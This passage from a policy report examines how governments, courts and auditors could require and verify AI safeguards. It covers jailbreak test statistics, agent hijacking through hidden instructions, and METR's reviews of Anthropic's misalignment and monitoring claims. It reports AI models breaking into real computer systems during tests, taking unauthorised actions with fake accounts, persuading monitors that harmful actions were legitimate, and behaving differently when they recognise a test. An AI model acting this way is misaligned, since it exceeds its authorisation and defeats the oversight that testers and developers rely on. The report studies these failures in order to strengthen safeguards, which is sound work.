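A third bank of at least 2,000 questions tests the content of the model's answers, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. Providers must update the banks regularly, which makes it a little harder to train a model on the test questions.

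The limit on over-refusal has a political purpose as well as a practical one. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. The standard lists 31 risks, including threats to the state and to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and privacy violations. It has no separate category for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

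This helps explain how some Chinese developers can meet strict rules at home and still score poorly on tests of whether their models refuse dangerous requests, as Z.ai and DeepSeek did on HarmBench. The comparison is imperfect because the versions tested abroad may differ from those Chinese regulators assessed. The standard also lets providers write their own questions, and it covers services in China, not models that people download elsewhere. But China has shown that a government can apply one pair of refusal thresholds to hundreds of services. Another country could keep the method and replace the political questions with ones about weapons and cybercrime.

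### US federal controls on the most capable models

The US government has no comparable standard. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to advanced models before release. Lawfare reported in October that this access could last up to 30 days and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let officials see how a model behaves, but the order does not let them make a developer fix a weak safeguard.

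The government took a much firmer step on 12 June, when it used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to Lawfare, this forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system in practice. After seeing Anthropic have to withdraw its models, other developers have good reason to wait for official approval, even if no law requires it.

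The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Lagging developers therefore can't use the framework to work out which safeguards they need, as they could with the published conditions of an ordinary licence.

These measures applied to the developers with the most capable models, not those with the weakest safeguards. CSIS links the government's new concern to Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Yet the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in July also came from Anthropic and OpenAI. A very capable model can be dangerous even with good safeguards, so the government's caution may have been justified. But restricting the strongest models doesn't improve the safeguards on slightly weaker ones.

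As of the end of June 2026, when CSIS's analysis ends, Congress had not agreed on a national law either. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a much lighter national law that would override them.

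The effect of preemption would depend on what replaced the state laws. A national law copied from SB 53 would give companies one set of rules but still let each choose its own safeguards. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove even the duty to follow a published policy.

California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would allow compliance with an equivalent federal rule to replace compliance with the whole Act, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits.

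### Two cases in which companies had to catch up

Governments have moved faster on narrower harms with visible victims. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok on the social network X to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened another two days later. The European Commission began formal proceedings against X on 26 January.

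X restricted Grok's image tools while regulators were still at work. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, which mostly reduced the number of people who could misuse it. On 14 January it said it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes still obtained sexualised images, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same requests, so xAI lacked a safeguard that its main rivals already had.

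The EU then banned AI "nudification" apps through amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December. Makers of apps built only for these purposes have to stop selling them in the EU. For makers of general image generators such as Grok, the practical way to comply is to run safeguards that reliably block these images. For them, the ban works much like a diffusion mandate that requires a result, although it took 11 months to arrive.

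California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish this protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made.

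Some of the largest companies changed their products before the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Families had sued both companies over the deaths of teenagers, so the lawsuits and publicity probably prompted much of the change. The law matters more for smaller operators that have never faced a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation.

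SB 243 avoids the main weakness of SB 53, because an operator can't comply by promising little. But it sets no minimum success rate for recognising a user in danger, so an operator with a poor detector could comply and still miss many people who need help.

### Negligence as a slower route

Courts can also hold laggards liable after an accident for lacking an available safeguard. In March 1928 a storm off the New Jersey coast sank two coal barges under tow. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. The tug owners argued that most tug companies did not supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held them liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

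A careless AI developer would have a weaker defence than the tug owners, because it couldn't even argue that its whole industry omitted the safeguard. A victim's lawyer could point to the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI run and ask why the defendant had none.

In a later case, from 1947, Hand reasoned that a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected $5 million of harm each year, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, and a defendant could bring experts to argue that they are much lower than the plaintiff claims.

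The victim must also prove that the missing safeguard caused the harm. A developer could reply that the attacker would have used another model, or that the attacker's crime was the real cause. The RAISE Act expressly leaves developers free to argue that someone else is responsible. But it also preserves duties under other laws, so following a weak framework would not by itself protect a developer from a negligence claim.

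Even a successful lawsuit is slow. The tug owners lost their appeal four years after the storm, while AI developers replace their models every few months. By the time a court ruled on a filter from 2026, attackers' methods and the available safeguards might have changed completely. Other companies would still learn from the ruling that copying their laxest rivals is legally risky.

### Government contracts and insurance

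Governments can also set conditions as customers, without imposing a new duty on the whole industry. FAR.AI suggests using its minimum standard this way. The US government already attaches conditions to the language models it buys, but the rules it issued in December 2025 concern truthfulness and political neutrality, not resistance to jailbreaks. Contract terms have little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers or to other governments.

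Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging more for weak safeguards, as cyber insurers do for clients without secure logins. So far, some are withdrawing cover instead, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A developer without cover pays its own losses, which gives it some reason to be careful. But the worst disasters could cost far more than the company is worth, and insurance would then help only if the law required developers to buy enough of it.

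## How adoption can be checked

A rule that requires a safeguard also needs a way to check whether developers have adopted it. For a filter, this means checking whether it exists, covers every user, works, and stays on after the developer updates its system, which takes more than one kind of evidence.

| Question | Most useful evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Documents, confirmed by an inspector inside the company | A document may describe a plan or a system that nobody runs |
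| Does it cover every user? | Test accounts on each version of the service, and traffic records | Testers may overlook the one version that lacks it |
| Does it work? | Attacks by outsiders | The attacks may be weak or familiar to the developer |
| Does it stay on? | Repeated tests, logs and incident reports | The developer may not have noticed the fault |

### Finding out whether a safeguard exists and covers everyone

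Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. An inspector can check such an account for contradictions with the company's promises. But the company decides what to include, and it can make mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier edition, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". To confirm that a filter is running, an inspector has to examine the software that handles users' requests and talk to the engineers who maintain it.

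Developers can leave gaps in coverage by accident. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. It then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Anthropic has some of the strongest filters in use, so developers that invest less in safeguards may well have similar gaps.

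An outside inspector can look for gaps in a developer's safeguards by sending the same harmful requests through the consumer app, the API and any cloud company that resells the model. The inspector also needs a list of customers for whom the developer has turned off filters, such as approved security researchers.

Inspectors can use traffic records to cross-check whether a developer's output filter runs on every answer. If the developer answered 1 million requests in a day but the filter scored only 940,000 answers, the other 60,000 reached users unscreened. Inspectors can find this gap without reading anyone's conversations. The comparison wouldn't catch a filter that scores every answer but has a threshold too high to block any.

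### Finding out whether it stays on

An inspection can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and filters. A regulator could send harmful test requests every day to detect such changes. If an update let 6% of traffic bypass the filter at random, 50 test requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that got through:

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The tests would miss a gap that affected only one group of business customers, unless the regulator had the same type of account. The developer could also recognise the regulator's accounts and treat them differently, so the regulator would have to disguise them and replace them regularly.

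Logs let an inspector see what happened before a test, but only if someone searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access and included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found these tests in August while collecting records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records in two stages and found no other incident as serious.

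Incident reports have the same weakness, since even a developer legally required to report incidents can't report one it hasn't noticed. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed that model's sabotage risk in March, it based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). The break-in happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months, even at a company that looks for such incidents.

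### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers draw 1,000 attacks at random and none succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

If the true success rate were above 0.3%, a test of 1,000 attempts would find at least one success at least 95% of the time. Under a shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* attempts without a success.

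| Upper limit on the success rate | Attempts needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

A single success in the last test would raise the number of attempts needed to about 47,000. Even a model well within the limit may fail. If its true success rate is 0.005%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 attempts without a success. A regulator should therefore either expect to fail some models that meet the limit or run a larger test that allows a few successes.

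Even a very low success rate can leave an attacker with many combinations that work. FAR.AI drew its 1,000 random combinations from more than 100 million. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood all 1,000, but a success rate just under 0.3% would still mean that nearly 300,000 combinations work against them. If 0.01% of attempts succeed against a model, an attacker who can automate 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless account monitors stop the attempts first.

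The limit applies only to the kind of attack that was sampled. FAR.AI's expert broke Gemini 3.1 Pro far more often than random search did. All 500 of the expert's combinations failed on the two strongest models, which gives a separate limit of about 0.6% for attacks like the expert's. Neither limit covers attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which Timm and colleagues left for later versions of their standard.

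The calculation also depends on how varied the attacks are and how accurately the answers are judged. A thousand rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than a thousand different attacks. If the system that judges the answers misses 23.6% of successful attacks, as FAR.AI's did, the limit for 1,000 single attempts rises from 0.3% to about 0.4%.

### Four levels of audit

Attacks from outside can't show how a company makes safety decisions or whether it monitors models that only its own staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of whole companies to check both. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

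| Level | What the auditor can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with more inside access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same range of matters, taking still less on trust | No |
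| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | No |

Today's best audits therefore can't rule out deception. They can still catch honest mistakes and vague claims, and they make lying riskier for the company.

Audits at higher levels require more access. Depending on the level, auditors might interview staff and see a model's internals, training records and the minutes of safety decisions. Companies could protect their secrets by showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on company premises. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users.

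Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds, such as a particular filter setting, and to lapse if they change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated checks for anything that changes daily.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditing needs meaningful safety standards that companies have strong incentives to meet, but they describe the field's standards as nascent. An auditor who checks a company only against its own framework, as in the audits that Illinois will require, can confirm that the company followed the framework but not whether its models are safe. A diffusion mandate would give auditors a more useful standard, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks.

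### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work with Anthropic shows how hard it is to verify even a leading developer's claims. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the possibility that they pursue aims Anthropic did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

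The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not credit Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training for the low risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

One problem was that Anthropic's test of its models' ability to evade monitoring did not cover some relevant tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. Some of the incidents also involved a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which made METR doubt that whole line of argument.

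The internal version of the report contained examples of worrying behaviour, with the monitors' responses, that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. It recommended publishing four of the withheld items and having red-teamers attack the whole monitoring system.

METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about another part of Anthropic's February report, on the automation of research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Both conclusions depended on the limits of current models, so the same evidence would support them less well as models improve.

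More access solves only part of the problem. METR later studied in more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used this extra access, again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of this evidence.

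These reviews concern misalignment and automated research, which are much harder to assess than a filter against misuse. An inspector can attack a filter thousands of times and count the failures. Anthropic gave METR far more information than most developers have shown any outsider, but METR still found large gaps. A regulator would probably learn less from a lagging developer that is reluctant to cooperate.

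### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may be more common than it believes. If a model also hides its abilities during a test, its developer may decide that the model doesn't need strong safeguards.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The testers will measure a rate of 0.2%. If 1,000 test runs show no misbehaviour but the model recognised 900 of them, only 100 are informative, and the rule of three's upper limit on the misbehaviour rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. In practice, nobody knows exactly how many tests a model recognised.

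When a model behaves better in a test, experts can disagree about whether it has improved or has recognised the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of UK AISI's 43 test runs. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested.

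A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected to real systems. A model might attack a computer it thinks is simulated but not one it thinks is real, so a model that behaves badly in an artificial test may be less dangerous than it appears.

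Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look more like ordinary work, or by examining records of real use. They can also read a model's activations for signs that it has identified the input as a likely test, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. But more capable models may detect smaller clues, examining real conversations raises privacy problems, and the tools for reading activations are not yet fully reliable. The problem mostly affects tests of a model's own conduct and refusals. A separate filter only scores the text it receives, so it should treat a test the same way as a real request.

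### Companies that game a test

A company can cheat on safeguard tests even if its model behaves the same in tests as in use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run their full pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers discovered the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI developer could similarly submit a cautious version of its model for testing and sell a more permissive one, or tighten its filters for the testers' accounts.

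The version outsiders test can also differ from the released one for innocent reasons. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on observations from 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication. Elsewhere it calls the snapshot it examined "Model 3 Early". A developer that keeps improving a model until its release can't give outsiders the final version weeks in advance.

One countermeasure is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector with access to the company's servers can compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in use. The fingerprint doesn't cover filters or standing instructions unless the inspector includes them, and even a harmless update changes it. Regulators should therefore also repeat some tests through ordinary accounts after release, just as the researchers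 tested vehicles on the road.

Testing only the final version also misses harm that occurs earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to provide such evaluators itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the example supports its argument.

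The tested company often chooses its testers too. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where financial auditors failed to prevent huge frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for lenient ones, and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want other ways to pay auditors.

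A company can influence an assessment even when it doesn't pay for it. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company to be independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

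Anthropic has since improved the terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. The team has six people, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may tell readers what access it actually had. The new terms answer part of Gyges's criticism, but METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

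### Who could do the checking

Government testers, private auditors and an industry body could each do part of this work. The table compares their positions in December 2026.

| Verifier | Legal powers | Capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None to demand access | Experienced red-teamers and agreements with four large developers | Companies or the US government can interrupt its access |
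| CAISI | None to order repairs | Testing agreements with five developers | Depends on voluntary agreements and current US policy |
| EU AI Office | Can request information and access to models, and the Commission can fine developers | Little public record of enforcement so far | "State of the art" has no fixed meaning |
| Private auditors | Only those in their contracts, until a law gives them more | A few specialist groups with small teams | Often depend on the company for access or money |
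| Industry body with legal powers | None, because it does not exist yet | Could draw staff and fees from the whole industry | Large developers might control it |

UK AISI has the strongest public record of finding weaknesses, but its agreements are with companies that are already willing to cooperate. CAISI's agreements include xAI, so it can examine at least one lagging developer's models before release.

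Of the five, only the EU AI Office can already demand evidence from an unwilling developer whose models are available in the EU. It could hire outside specialists or use UK AISI's methods to make up for a lack of experience. Its first cases will show whether it can obtain useful evidence quickly enough when models change every few months.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that private auditing avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. UK AISI's record suggests that a government can build a skilled team, but one team can't audit every developer. If each company needs six people, as at Anthropic, the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would need 54. Audits also take time. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio's trial review of one section of Anthropic's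 February report took two months and involved 110 pages of extra material and more than 70 follow-up questions.

Voluntary private audits also tend to miss the lagging companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which hold the top four places in the index. None of the five lowest scorers took part. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a pledge doesn't give an auditor a right of entry.

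Funding is another obstacle. Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay for evaluations. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to work as an evaluator. A law could instead charge every developer a fee and let the regulator assign auditors, which would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor.

An industry body could organise this system. In the US securities industry, brokerage firms generally have to join FINRA, a government-supervised private body that writes rules, inspects members and can fine or expel them. An AI equivalent could hire specialists at industry salaries and require laggards to join. But its largest members would benefit from rules that suit their own products. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors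 of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

Creating either body would require legislation, and training enough auditors would take even longer. Regulators can begin by testing attacks on models through the developers' public services, which requires no permission from the developers and has already exposed the weaknesses in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could then send their limited inspection staff to companies that do badly in these tests and to a random selection of the others, because a company can do well in them and still have a gap in coverage or a monitor that nobody has turned on.

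## What tests of open-weight models show

Anyone can download an open-weight model and attack it without the developer's cooperation. Governments and independent testers have published results for several such models, most of them Chinese. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

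### Which safeguards survive publication

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* distinguishes safeguards built into a model from those applied to the service around it. Developers can build safeguards into a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data or by training it to refuse. Monitoring and access control are part of the service, so they don't come with the weights.

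| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Remains | Remains until someone trains the copy on that material |
| Refusal training | Remains | Remains, but the user can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Cover every user | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Account review and bans | Cover every user | Absent |
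| Later repairs | Reach every user | Reach only users who download the new version |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |

A model's refusals often need adjusting after release. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes giving models the same 542 biology prompts at regular intervals. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one of Anthropic's hosted models answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A change like this reaches all of a hosted model's customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version, but people can keep using the old one.

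*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two set-ups of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One was Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, and the other ran the published weights on another company's servers without one. With the filter, 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones went unanswered. Without it, the model refused 86.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 4% of the harmless ones. Moonshot's filter therefore stopped most of the unsafe answers that refusal training had missed, but leaving so many harmless prompts unanswered would annoy almost any customer. Agarwal worked alone, and the filter may not account for the whole difference because the model's reasoning was on only in the first set-up.

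### Three government tests

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the comparison was not simply between open and closed models.

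CAISI also used simulations to test agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the leading American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that an older DeepSeek model tried to send login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

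CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. Its refusals apparently depend on a stated malicious purpose, not on the work itself. In biology, it answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones.

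Two weeks later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. They had it attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

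Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation was easier to attack than many real networks because it had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the end.

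### Having a safeguard and having one that works

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the models in the government tests, have refusal training, as do the models FAR.AI tested. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but 98% to 100% of requests succeeded once they had jailbroken it. This model would fully comply with a law that required only refusal training, or that tested it only with direct requests.

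Adding a few old attacks to the test might not help. Agarwal gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a fixed set of adversarial prompts, on which a lower score means a safer model. It scored 0.032, better than Kimi K3 (0.048), OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.053) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.203). A regulator using this set would have ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most robust of the four. FAR.AI's attacks were much more effective, so a regulator needs to include the strongest publicly known attacks.

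Refusals can also come too late when a model works as an agent. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models in December 2026. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times per model in an isolated environment. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking an action.

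Asking again also helped. The average share of requests that a model carried out at least once in five tries was 28.8%. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figure rose from 44.2% for a single run to 68.3% for five. If each run had been independent, it would have reached about 95%:

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 95%

The actual figure is lower because the model refused some requests every time. Testing each request once would therefore understate the risk, but calculating the odds as if every attempt were independent would overstate it. On a hosted service, the developer can notice a user who keeps repeating a dangerous request, but nobody can do this for a copy on a private computer.

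### How far open models trail closed ones

The weak safeguards of open-weight models matter more as the models become more capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The estimate is based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts. The other is a set of simulated networks, including the one used in the Kimi K3 test. The table compares AISI's results with CAISI's.

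| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
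| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Less than 7 months |

A model's measured performance can depend as much on the choice of test as on the model. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI measured a gap of about eight months using tests that included unpublished ones. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

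The open models are affordable to use. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far as the other two.

### What the window means for a mandate

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Companies can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get similarly capable models that lack the same safeguards.

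Lawmakers have the same few months, which is usually too little time to write a law. If a closed model gains a dangerous new cyber skill in January and the lag stays the same, an open-weight model will have that skill between May and August. The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect 11 months after the Grok scandal. A law that took as long would take effect in December, four to seven months after the skill became available to anyone. Even with the longer lag of 2025, the law would have been one to five months late.

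A mandate therefore has to be in force before the capability appears. Lawmakers could write requirements that take effect automatically when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. The first models to cross it will probably be closed, so regulators could use their test results as a warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

The window also limits what a mandate for hosted models can achieve, because attackers stopped by a filter can turn to an open-weight model a few months later. But filters remain useful as long as closed models stay ahead, since the next closed model will have abilities that open-weight models lack.

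If a lagging developer sells hosted access to an equally capable model with poor safeguards, attackers don't have to wait. Requiring such developers to match leading developers' safeguards would give defenders the months that AISI's estimate assumes they have.

The lag may not stay at four to seven months. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. At the current lag, open-weight models would match them between August and November, but AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether they will. Kimi K3 had not matched them in July, when it failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks. The most capable models succeeded in 20 on average.

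### What these tests can't show

The government testers have interests of their own. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. UK AISI leaves the names of closed models out of its jailbreak comparisons, while these reports name the open ones, so the public sees more of the open models' failures than of the closed models'.

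There are reasons to trust the main findings anyway. CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it published favourable findings about GLM-5.2. FAR.AI, which is not a government body, found the same weakness in a later DeepSeek model that CAISI had found in earlier ones.

A harder problem is that the tests rarely compare like with like. Their conditions in 2026 differed in several ways:

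| Test | How testers ran the open-weight model | Filters on the closed models |
|---|---|---|
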